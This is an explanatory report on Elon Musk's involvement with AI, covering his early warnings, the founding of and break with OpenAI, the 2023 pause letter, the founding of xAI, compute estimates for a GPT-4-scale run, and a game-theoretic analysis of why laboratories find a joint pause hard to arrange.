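# Elon Musk, the 2023 AI pause letter and xAI

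## Musk and AI before 2023

Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has warned since 2014 that artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger the human race. In 2015 he helped found the AI company OpenAI, largely because he worried about what AI might do if others controlled it. He left in 2018 after a quarrel that had much to do with the price of computing power. *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam* (Mathews, 2023) reports that in March 2023 he signed "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter that urged companies to wait six months before making AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The same month he started his own AI company, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Critics and defenders have argued ever since about how seriously to take his warnings when he builds the technology he warns about.

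### How a large language model is trained

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. It uses a neural network, a very long series of additions and multiplications whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the output is gibberish at first. In training, the program takes a passage from an enormous collection of text, and the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. The program then works out, for each parameter, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the actual next token more likely, and shifts them all a little in that direction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. To predict well across so much text, the network has to learn grammar, facts and some ability to work through a problem, though no programmer writes any of these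 in. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers to make it a usable chatbot.

The long computation in which the model learns, before anyone uses it, is the training run. Its size is the training compute: the total arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

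where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Each parameter costs about two operations per token when the network makes its guess and about four more when the program works out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take some 95 years over it. Ten thousand such chips, if they shared the work perfectly, would take three and a half days. The chips in question are GPUs (graphics processing units), which engineers first designed to draw images for video games and which do thousands of small calculations at once.

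So far, AI models trained with more compute have been more capable. A larger network can hold more patterns, and a longer training run gives it more text to learn them from. Researchers have found that the error in a model's predictions falls along a fairly smooth curve as compute grows. The curve flattens, so each further improvement takes several times as much compute as the last. No theory guarantees that this pattern will hold, and better methods and data can also produce a more capable model with the same chips. Still, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit that published the pause letter, wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as "a good proxy" for a model's power. Anyone who wants a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time,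 has to pay for a great many GPUs.

### Warnings and a research grant, 2014 and 2015

Before he became known for his warnings about AI, Musk was an early investor in DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, according to Pastis (2023), in *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.'* Musk made that remark at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology symposium in October 2014. He compared AI developers to the man in the story who has the pentagram and the holy water and is wrongly sure he can control the demon. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) reports that he also called AI potentially the "biggest existential threat" to mankind and asked for an international regulatory framework.

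Three months later, Musk signed an open letter on AI for the first time. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), then less than a year old, announced it on 11 January 2015 (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) recommended more research into making AI systems "robust and beneficial", so that they do what people want them to do. It asked for much less than the 2023 letter would, and did not ask anyone to stop work. That helps to explain why its signatories came from almost every side of the later disputes. They included DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the Google researcher Ilya Sutskever, who would soon co-found OpenAI, and the head of the GPU maker Nvidia.

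Musk went further than most of them and, within days, pledged $10 million to FLI to pay for the research. Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You* quotes him explaining that leading researchers were saying AI safety mattered and that he agreed with them. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, FLI said it would spend the money on 37 research projects, including a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under meaningful human control.

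Critics of the pause letter later brought up this money. Alexander found in *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022) that the Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) another $4 million in 2021 and that Musk was one of FLI's advisers. Reuters, covering the letter in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, described the foundation as a major donor. FLI's *Finances* credits Musk with the seed money for its first grant programme, but names the programmer Vitalik Buterin as its largest donor "by far" and rules out donations from any AI company, including Musk's. The two gifts total $14 million, and FLI spent $46 million in 2025 alone, so it has long since stopped depending on Musk.

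### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk the idea for OpenAI. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

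The argument for building AI despite fearing it depends on the premises that nobody can stop AI and that the newcomer will handle it better than the leading firm. Its weakness is that every other laboratory can reason the same way, and each new laboratory adds to the competition the others face.

Musk had his own grounds for the second premise. Pastis writes that Musk later said he had fallen out with Google's co-founder Larry Page, whom he thought "cavalier" about the technology. A commenter under *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, a collection of the founders' emails on the forum LessWrong, doubted that this was the real motive and guessed that Musk could have swapped the complaint about Page for other criticisms of his competitors. That is hard to test. In Musk's favour, he gave the "demon" warning more than a year before OpenAI existed and the $10 million eleven months before,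 when he had no AI laboratory of his own to promote.

OpenAI opened in December 2015. Its website said it aimed to build AI that would benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", as quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The founders also said that the damage human-level AI could do was as hard to imagine as the good, according to *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015). Musk thought AI was dangerous and responded by founding a laboratory to build it, as he would again in 2023.

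The billion dollars was Musk's idea. Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce ten times that "to avoid sounding hopeless" and promised to cover whatever others did not give, according to OpenAI (2024), in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*. The nonprofit in fact raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. (Reports of the later court case put Musk's share at $38 million.)

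He also wanted OpenAI to move quickly. In February 2016 he wrote to his colleagues that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" was rising every year, that it was better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them, and that OpenAI needed a high sense of urgency. OpenAI published the email during its legal fight with him, in a selection titled *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024).

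### The break of 2017 and 2018

The need for computing power upset the arrangement. In February 2016, Sutskever had written that AI lacked key ideas, that ideas came from top people, and that massive clusters of machines mattered less. By June 2017 he was telling Musk that 95% of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. Engineers had learned to use hundreds of GPUs in a single experiment, and the smallest cluster that could compete had grown ten- to a hundredfold. In July he asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that one of Google's research groups had around 100,000, and thought that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at almost any task. Donations could not pay for that. According to OpenAI, Musk and the other founders had agreed by that summer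 that they needed a for-profit company, and they then had to decide who would control it.

In the summer of 2017 Musk was still warning about AI in public, telling American state governors that it was a "fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". On 11 August an OpenAI program beat top professional players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk emailed the team that this was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. In a tweet dated 12 August, which Pastis reproduces, he rated the risk from AI as vastly greater than the risk from North Korea. This could be hypocrisy, but it is also consistent with Musk believing what he tweeted and concluding that he should be in charge.

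He did ask to be in charge. He wanted a majority of the shares, the post of chief executive and, in his own words of 13 September, to "unequivocally have initial control of the company". OpenAI's summary of that email stops there. The sentence goes on to say that this would change quickly, and Musk sketched a board that would grow to sixteen members and leave him with a 25% influence. Brockman and Sutskever did not trust the second half. They wrote to him on 20 September that he said he did not want to control the final AGI, but had shown them in the negotiation that absolute control mattered a great deal to him. As the company came closer to AGI, they feared, he would keep control "despite current intent to the contrary". They reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship, and that he himself worried about Hassabis creating one. (They had doubts about Altman too, and asked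 whether AGI was truly his main motivation.)

Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough. He told the others they could either go off on their own or continue as a nonprofit. He said he would provide no more money until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". Over the winter he pressed to fold OpenAI into Tesla instead. At the end of January 2018 he told the others that they were on a path of "certain failure relative to Google", and he left in late February.

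Musk and OpenAI's founders disagree about why he left. In 2018 Musk publicly cited a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's own AI work, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk history with ChatGPT maker OpenAI* (2022). OpenAI's founders say that he left because they would not give him control or merge with Tesla, and that he told them he would build an AGI competitor inside Tesla. Altman testified in 2026 that the founders felt no single person should control AGI, and that staff who disliked Musk's "hardcore" style were happier without him, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Musk argues that he funded a charity that Altman and Brockman turned into a moneymaking business behind his back. He took them to court, but a jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with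 Elon Musk* (2026).

The emails support OpenAI's version of Musk's departure, though his opponent in a lawsuit chose which ones to publish. They show that in 2017 he was open to a for-profit company, provided he led it. His charge that OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose mostly concerns events after he left, since OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, a year after his departure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. But his remark about free funding for a startup shows that he already had the grievance in September 2017. The conflict of interest was also real if he meant to build AGI at Tesla, but it doesn't fully explain why he left.

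### ChatGPT and GPT-4

Musk did not expect OpenAI to matter without him. In December 2018 he said that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, its chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%", and that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. OpenAI did need the money, and in 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' capital and pay them a capped return. Microsoft became its largest backer. Musk asked OpenAI to state explicitly that he had no financial interest in the subsidiary, and OpenAI says he turned down several offers of shares in it.

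OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on 30 November 2022. Three days later Musk tweeted that it was "scary good" and that "dangerously strong AI" was not far off. GPT-4, a considerably more capable model, followed on 14 March 2023. By then the leading developers of such models were OpenAI, Google with DeepMind, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. Musk had no part in running any of them, and Tesla's AI work was on cars and a humanoid robot. Pastis reports that in a CNBC interview that May, Musk called himself "a huge idiot" for leaving OpenAI before it became successful.

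## The letter and the new company, March and April 2023

The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Musk's new AI company was then thirteen days old, though the press did not yet know it existed. Within days of the letter, some people suspected that he wanted to slow his competitors down, and newspapers found the company in mid-April, which gave the suspicion some support. Whether the suspicion is fair depends largely on the letter's exact terms and on how much a six-month pause would have delayed a company that had not yet trained anything.

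### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on "all AI labs" to immediately pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors", and that governments should "step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs could not arrange this quickly.

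The letter proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers would help policymakers set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power and make companies liable for harm. The signatories argued that the time had come for two measures that OpenAI had recently written might be important "at some point": getting independent review before training new systems, and having the most advanced developers limit the growth of computing power.

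The letter stated that its signatories were not asking for a halt to AI development in general. On 31 March the Future of Life Institute added that other research could go on and that people could keep using systems already on the market. It described the target as "a very small pool of actors". OpenAI could therefore have kept selling access to GPT-4, and anyone could have founded a laboratory, hired researchers, bought chips and trained a model up to GPT-4's level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote in TIME that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that he had not signed because the letter was "asking for too little".

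Journalists sometimes left out these limits. Agence France-Presse wrote in *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* (ABS-CBN, 2023) that Musk had founded his company despite calling for "an overall pause in developing artificial intelligence". CNBC, in a story carried by NBC Connecticut, described a halt on "any research" into models more advanced than GPT-4. Musk would have broken his own demand by starting work on a chatbot if the letter had called for an overall pause, but he didn't break it as written, because the letter left companies free to hire, buy chips and train smaller models.

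The threshold was the vaguest part. "More powerful" could refer to the compute that goes into a model or to what the model can do, and these do not always increase together. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the letter cites, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Altman complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). The Institute replied to such criticism that a pause could, for example, apply to training runs above some amount of computation. It did not give a number, and OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4.

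The signatories also did not explain how anyone would verify a pause, as Wired pointed out in *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*. An early draft of the letter listed "the currently-being-trained GPT-5" among the systems to stop, but OpenAI told Wired that it was not training GPT-5. The final version leaves the phrase out. If OpenAI was telling the truth, the people who wanted a verifiable pause had been wrong about what the leading laboratory was doing that month, and they had no way to check.

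### From the first recruiting to the filing

Musk's project predated both the letter and the release of GPT-4. On 27 February 2023, Jon Victor and Jessica Lessin reported in The Information that he had approached AI researchers in recent weeks about a new laboratory to develop an alternative to ChatGPT. They cited two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the effort and a third who had heard about the conversations. They also interviewed Igor Babuschkin, a researcher who had just left DeepMind and whom Musk wanted to lead the work. Babuschkin said that the goal was to improve "the reasoning abilities and the factualness" of language models and that the project was in its infancy, according to Prakash's *Elon Musk is working on a rival to the ‘woke’ A.I. company* (2023).

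So the evidence for the recruiting comes from a named participant as well as anonymous ones, and the recruiting was public almost a month before the date on the letter. "Secretly" is therefore too strong in the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk secretly working on AI despite calling for six-month development pause* (2023). Anyone who followed the technology press in March could have known that Musk was trying to build a competitor to OpenAI, but they would have had to search the Nevada company register to learn that he had already set up a company.

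The state register is the firmest evidence in the chronology. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), from Nevada's business portal, gives 9 March 2023 as the formation date of X.AI Corp., which became known as xAI. It lists two documents from that day: the articles of incorporation of a for-profit company and an initial list, the form on which a Nevada company names its officers. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* adds that Musk was the sole director, that Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's fortune, was the secretary, and that the company had authorised 100 million shares. That figure is the number of shares the company could issue, and does not mean that anyone had invested. A company can register long before it has staff or equipment, so the filing is good evidence of Musk's intention on 9 March but does not show how far he had got.

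GPT-4 came out five days later. The letter followed on 22 March and reached the news on the 29th, when Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories. The Institute had meant to keep it under embargo for longer, but somebody shared it early on social media. Musk had signed by the 29th, and his company was roughly two to three weeks old when he did, depending on the day.

On 11 April, Business Insider reported that Musk had bought about 10,000 GPUs for an AI project at Twitter, which he had taken over the previous October. All the details come from unnamed people. Digital Trends relayed that two people with knowledge of the matter put the cost at tens of millions of dollars, and that the project was at an early stage. Data Center Dynamics noted that the reports did not name the supplier or make clear whether Musk or Twitter had paid. SiliconANGLE wrote that Twitter had bought the chips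 "in recent months", which could mean before the letter, after it or both. The reports do not establish whether Musk ordered the chips after signing the letter, which would look worse for him than ordering them before.

That evening Musk gave the BBC an interview at Twitter's headquarters. According to the BBC's running coverage (Durbin, Jackson and colleagues, 2023), he agreed to it at a few hours' notice and had it broadcast live on Spaces, Twitter's audio service. CNBC reports that his answer about the GPUs came from this interview. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Everyone and Their Dog is Buying GPUs,' Musk Says*, he was asked about the report that Twitter had bought some 10,000 of them. Musk replied that it seemed like "everyone and their dog" was buying GPUs, and that "Twitter and Tesla are certainly buying GPUs".

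Musk's reply confirmed on the record that Twitter was buying chips, which until then only anonymous sources had said. But it was evasive. He didn't say how many chips or what they were for, and he brought in Tesla, which already had its own AI work. He also didn't mention that he was the sole director of X.AI, a month-old company. No one has shown that anything in the reply was false, but a listener would have come away thinking that Musk's companies were doing what every other company was doing.

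Three days later, on Friday 14 April, the Wall Street Journal reported on the company, having been the first to obtain the Nevada filing, according to Silicon Republic. The Financial Times reported the same day that Musk was assembling a team and seeking money for a competitor to OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk reportedly seeking to launch AI startup* (2023). Its unnamed sources said that he had secured thousands of Nvidia GPUs and was talking to investors in SpaceX and Tesla. Tom's Hardware reported that he had hired Babuschkin and about half a dozen other specialists. Within days Musk was promising a chatbot called TruthGPT, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023).

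Business Insider's anonymous sources described an AI project inside Twitter, while the Financial Times's described a separate company that might train on Twitter's posts and use Tesla's computing resources. If Business Insider's sources were right about the chips, xAI itself may have owned no GPUs in April 2023. This makes little practical difference, since Musk controlled both Twitter and xAI and could have moved computing power between them, but the reports are not firm evidence that xAI bought 10,000 GPUs.

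### Musk's part in the letter

Max Tegmark, the physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. The Institute says its staff wrote it in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, and that the other signatories first learned of it when the Institute asked them to sign. Tegmark called it "quite hilarious" that people thought Musk was trying to slow down the competition, and said the campaign was "not about one company".

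Tegmark and the Institute had an interest in saying this, since a letter that seemed to serve one billionaire's business would have persuaded fewer people. When he spoke, the press had not yet found the filing, and it is unclear whether Tegmark knew of it. The critics' evidence was mostly Musk's donations to the Institute and his role as its adviser. Reuters at first reported, in a story that ThePrint carried, that the Musk Foundation was the Institute's primary funder according to the European Union's transparency register, and later corrected this. Musk's ties to the Institute are a reason to suspect him of shaping the letter, since a donor and adviser may well have influence without drafting anything, but they fall well short of showing that he did.

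Musk certainly signed the letter. Pranksters had added false names to the list before publication, but the Institute says it has verified those at the top, and Musk's is fourth. His reasons are harder to infer from the signature. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, told Wired that he had signed without agreeing with everything in the letter and without being personally worried about existential dangers. The Institute also acknowledged that not all signatories fully agreed with the letter.

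### Ten thousand GPUs and the GPT-4 threshold

The pause would formally have applied to xAI, because the signatories addressed "all AI labs". But it would not have affected a lab until that lab was ready to train a system more powerful than GPT-4, and xAI had no model yet. The effect on xAI would have depended on how soon it could reach that threshold with the chips Musk had reportedly bought.

A rough calculation is possible if one takes up the Institute's suggestion and measures power by training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI models, puts GPT-4 at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The time a cluster needs for a training run of that size is

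t = C / (n × p × u)

where C is again the training compute, n the number of chips, p the peak speed of each chip and u the utilisation, meaning the share of the peak speed that the chips keep up over a long run. Utilisation is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

Nobody has said publicly which chips Musk bought. The two most likely candidates are Nvidia's A100, released in 2020 with a peak of 312 trillion operations a second, and its successor, the H100, whose fastest version reaches 989 trillion. Assuming 35% utilisation, which is plausible for a new team, ten thousand A100s would carry out 10,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35, or about 1.09 × 10¹⁸, operations a second. They would need about 18 million seconds to match the computation used to train GPT-4.

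| | 10,000 A100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second at 35% utilisation | 1.09 × 10¹⁸ | 3.46 × 10¹⁸ |
| Days needed to match GPT-4's compute | 212 | 67 |
| Compute after six months (183 days), relative to GPT-4 | 0.86 times | 2.7 times |

With A100s, a cluster that started on the day of the letter and ran without a break would still have been short of GPT-4's compute when the six months ended, so the pause would not have forbidden anything xAI was able to do. With H100s, the cluster would have reached that threshold after a little over two months and would have had to stop for the remaining 116 days.

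The reported cost seems too low for 10,000 H100s. Tom's Hardware found the H100 on sale for about $30,600 at one retailer and for more than $40,000 on eBay. At the retailer's price, 10,000 would have cost $306 million. Business Insider's sources put the cost at tens of millions, or less than $10,000 a chip. Large customers get discounts, but they were unlikely to get two thirds off a product that was reselling above its list price. Either most of the chips were older and cheaper, such as the A100, or the sources were wrong about the number or the cost.

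The A100 result is fairly sensitive to utilisation. At 41% instead of 35%, the same cluster would just have matched GPT-4 within the six months. More importantly, both columns overstate what xAI could have done, because they assume that all 10,000 chips were installed and working on the first day, that a handful of new employees already had the data and software for a very large training run, and that nothing went wrong. In April, anonymous sources described the project as early-stage. A new team also normally trains smaller models first, to find its mistakes using less compute, and the letter would have allowed all of those. It seems unlikely that xAI could have reached the threshold before the autumn of 2023, whichever chips it had.

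### What six months would have cost

A six-month pause would have done very little harm to a newcomer in xAI's position and might have helped it a good deal. The company could have spent the whole period hiring, installing chips, collecting data and training models up to GPT-4's level while the companies ahead of it were not allowed to go further. It would have closed less than six months of the gap, because the leaders could have kept improving their methods and building data centres, and would have restarted faster when the pause ended.

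The Institute wrote that six months was not long enough for other countries to catch up. The same is probably true of xAI, given how hard it is to start from nothing, but a company can benefit from a delay without catching up completely.

OpenAI stood to lose the most relative to its competitors, since it had the best model and the others could have kept training until they matched it. But its immediate loss would have been modest. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", and in May he told a Senate hearing, under oath, that it had no plans to start within the next six months. If so, the pause would have forbidden training that OpenAI did not intend to start before the autumn. The company could have kept earning money from ChatGPT and GPT-4 throughout. It had also already delayed a release by that long, having held GPT-4 back for more than six months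 after training to work on its safety.

How much a pause would have set back the other leaders is harder to estimate. Google did not respond when Wired asked about the letter. A limit based on compute might hardly have affected Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released a year later, took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, slightly less than GPT-4. That figure is a loose inference from the model's test scores, but it suggests that in spring 2023 the "very small pool of actors" may have been only two or three companies.

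The prominent signatories fit this pattern to some extent, because the executives who signed were those with the least to lose from a pause. They include the chief executives of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, along with a few DeepMind researchers, but not the head of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. This is limited evidence, since most of the people on the list are professors and heads of nonprofits who had no AI company to protect, and any of those three heads who signed could have expected to be asked why their own laboratory had not already stopped.

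Musk's signature is therefore not good evidence of his intentions, since someone who sincerely feared AI would have signed, and so would someone who only wanted time to catch up. The company's existence doesn't settle which motive he had, or whether he had both. It does mean that he had a commercial interest in the pause that most readers of the letter didn't know about, and he would have been more believable if he had told them.

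Musk's defenders can fairly reply that the signatories asked for a pause of "at least" six months, to be followed by auditing, government oversight and legal liability. Those rules would have applied to xAI too once it had systems to regulate, and might have burdened a small company more than Google. A limit fixed at GPT-4's level would also have eventually constrained every serious newcomer. By December 2025 the largest data centre in the world could complete more than twenty training runs of that size each month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). If governments had imposed a moratorium and kept it until developers could show that their systems were safe, Musk might have ended up with an expensive company that was not allowed to compete.

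But few people close to the letter thought this would happen soon. Tegmark said that September that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*). Musk said in June that he hadn't thought anyone would agree to it (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). If he already believed that in March, he did not expect his signature to hurt xAI or delay OpenAI.

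## The reasons Musk gave for signing and for building

In 2023, Musk explained several times why he had signed the pause letter and why he had started xAI, and he had to explain both again in court three years later. His explanations are more consistent than his critics allowed, but only if he never expected anyone to pause. If he expected the letter to fail, his signature is weak evidence of what he would have done if it had succeeded.

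### What he said between May and November 2023

On 23 May, two months after the letter, Musk told a Wall Street Journal event that there should be "a significant third horse in the race", according to Axios' *Elon Musk teases new AI project* (2023). The other two were OpenAI, backed by Microsoft, and Google's DeepMind. He thought X.AI might work with Twitter and Tesla much as OpenAI worked with Microsoft. He also repeated that there was a "not zero chance" of AI turning out as in the *Terminator* films.

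Kyle Kosic, an xAI employee who had come from OpenAI, later gave the best argument for a third competitor. In a Twitter Spaces discussion on 14 July, he said that "the biggest danger of AI is monopolization by a couple of entities" (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*). Musk said in the same discussion that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI.

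Musk discussed the letter on 16 June at the VivaTech conference in Paris. "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause," he said, but he had wanted to state "for the record" that he thought there should be one. According to Mollman, Musk also repeated his call for strong regulation of advanced AI, which he described as a "risk to the public".

On 12 July, the day he launched xAI, Musk discussed AI on Twitter Spaces with members of Congress Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher. According to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China*, he said that he would "press pause" on really advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way". By this he meant a curious and truth-seeking system, and two days later he argued that a smarter AI would be less likely to wipe out humanity, according to Shin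 (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*.

In November xAI released Grok, and a user of X (formerly Twitter) pointed out that Musk had backed the letter only about six months earlier. Musk replied that he had signed it "knowing it was futile" and had wanted to be "on record as recommending a pause", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Admits Signing Open Letter On AI Limits 'Was Futile'*.

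Musk's June and November statements agree, which counts in his favour. He had already made the point about futility in June, so he did not invent it in November to get out of an awkward conversation about Grok. But the press had discovered his company in April, so even in June he had to explain why he had signed the letter.

The July explanation is not quite right, because Musk had begun recruiting for xAI and had registered the company before the letter came out. He therefore cannot have founded it in response to the laboratories ignoring the letter. He must have decided before he signed that a pause was unrealistic, which is roughly what he said in June and November.

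Musk's July remarks on regulation are harder to reconcile with the letter. He suggested that policymakers spend a few years learning about AI before overseeing it, and that the industry set up its own body, like the film studios' Motion Picture Association. The letter he had signed called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not quickly arrange a pause themselves. In the same conversation, Musk predicted that AI "smarter than any human at anything" would arrive within five or six years. If policymakers had followed his advice and his forecast was right, they would have had perhaps two or three years left to regulate before such AI arrived.

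### A game with two laboratories

Two days after the letter reached the news, Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit his company to a pause. On the podcast Hard Fork, Pichai called the difficulty "sort of a collective action problem". A collective action problem is one in which everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated, but each participant has a reason not to.

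A small game shows how this works: two laboratories, A and B, each decide whether to pause or race. The numbers rate each outcome by a laboratory's own standards, counting safety as well as money. A's number comes first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both laboratories pause, they gain time to make their systems safer and neither loses ground, so each gets 3. If both race, each keeps its position but runs a higher risk of disaster, and gets 2. A laboratory that pauses alone gets 1, because it loses its influence over the technology and still faces the danger, while its competitor gets 4 for an unchallenged lead.

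If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, though each would get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends only on the order of the four numbers, so it would be the same if the 4 were a 40.

The head of a laboratory in this position can sincerely ask everyone to pause and still keep training models. This is conditional support for a pause, meaning a willingness to stop only if the other developers also stop. The letter asked "all AI labs" to pause together, so a conditional supporter could sign it without promising to pause alone. Musk's July explanation follows the same reasoning. He preferred a joint pause but did not think he could get one, and he would rather race than watch the others do so.

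The game is a weaker defence of Musk than it first appears, because he was not yet a player when he started recruiting. OpenAI and Google already had models on the market and leads to lose, but Musk could have stayed out and paid for safety research, as he did in 2015. To justify entering, he needed a reason to think that the race would end better with xAI than without it. His two possible reasons were that he would build AI more safely than the others and that a third competitor would itself reduce the danger.

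If the danger is that one or two companies will control AI, as Kosic thought, then a strong third competitor helps. But the pause letter criticized an "out-of-control race" between laboratories, and another entrant makes a race faster and harder to stop. Someone can coherently believe that a joint pause would be best and that, failing one, three competitors are better than two. Acting on that belief by founding the third company, however, makes a joint pause less likely.

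### When an offer to stop could change the outcome

Suppose the reward for racing alone falls from 4 to 2.5 and everything else stays the same. This could happen if the law punished a laboratory that broke a pause, or if inspectors caught it so early that its lead lasted only weeks. It could also happen if the people in charge came to believe they could not control what they built.

| | B pauses | B races |
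|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B races, A should still race, since 2 is better than 1. But if B pauses, A now does better by pausing too, since 3 is better than 2.5. A's best choice has come to depend on what it expects B to do. If p is the probability that B pauses, A does better on average by pausing when

3p + 1(1 − p) > 2.5p + 2(1 − p)

which simplifies to p > 2/3. A therefore needs to be more than 67% confident in B. With the original 4 in place of the 2.5, pausing is always worse by exactly 1, however much A trusts B.

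Suppose both laboratories are racing and A offers to stop if B does. If a lone racer gets 4, B should ignore the offer, because A would do better by breaking its word once B stopped. If a lone racer gets 2.5, A would do better by keeping its word, so B has a reason to believe it. If the offer makes B more than two-thirds confident that A will stop, both stop, and each gets 3 instead of 2.

Even then, words may not be enough, because a laboratory that has already decided to race also wants its competitor to believe its offer. It gets 2.5 if the competitor pauses and only 2 if it doesn't. Open inspection would help. If B could watch A's training runs and restart quickly when A cheated, B would lose less by pausing first. Raising the lone pauser's number from 1 to 1.8 lowers the confidence B needs from 67% to 29%.

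More laboratories make a pause harder to arrange. Suppose that one laboratory that keeps racing is enough to spoil it, and that each of the other laboratories would keep its word with the same probability, independently of the rest. That probability has to exceed 67% with one other laboratory, 82% with two and 92% with five. By founding xAI, Musk made the pause he had asked for somewhat harder to arrange, but he also gained a laboratory whose work he could offer to stop.

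Musk would have had a lot to gain from a lone lead if he mainly feared that the wrong people would control advanced AI and he trusted himself with it, but little if he thought that nobody could control it.

Testimony from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests he was closer to the second view, at least in 2018. KTVU's *Live updates* quote Josh Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, on the meeting at which Musk told the staff he was leaving. Achiam recalled that Musk wanted to build AGI very fast because he worried that anyone else who got it "would do the wrong thing with it". Achiam objected that racing was unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. Greg Brockman remembered Musk saying that he would not work on safety because catching up mattered most. "If the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not, there's no purpose," Musk said, in Brockman's account.

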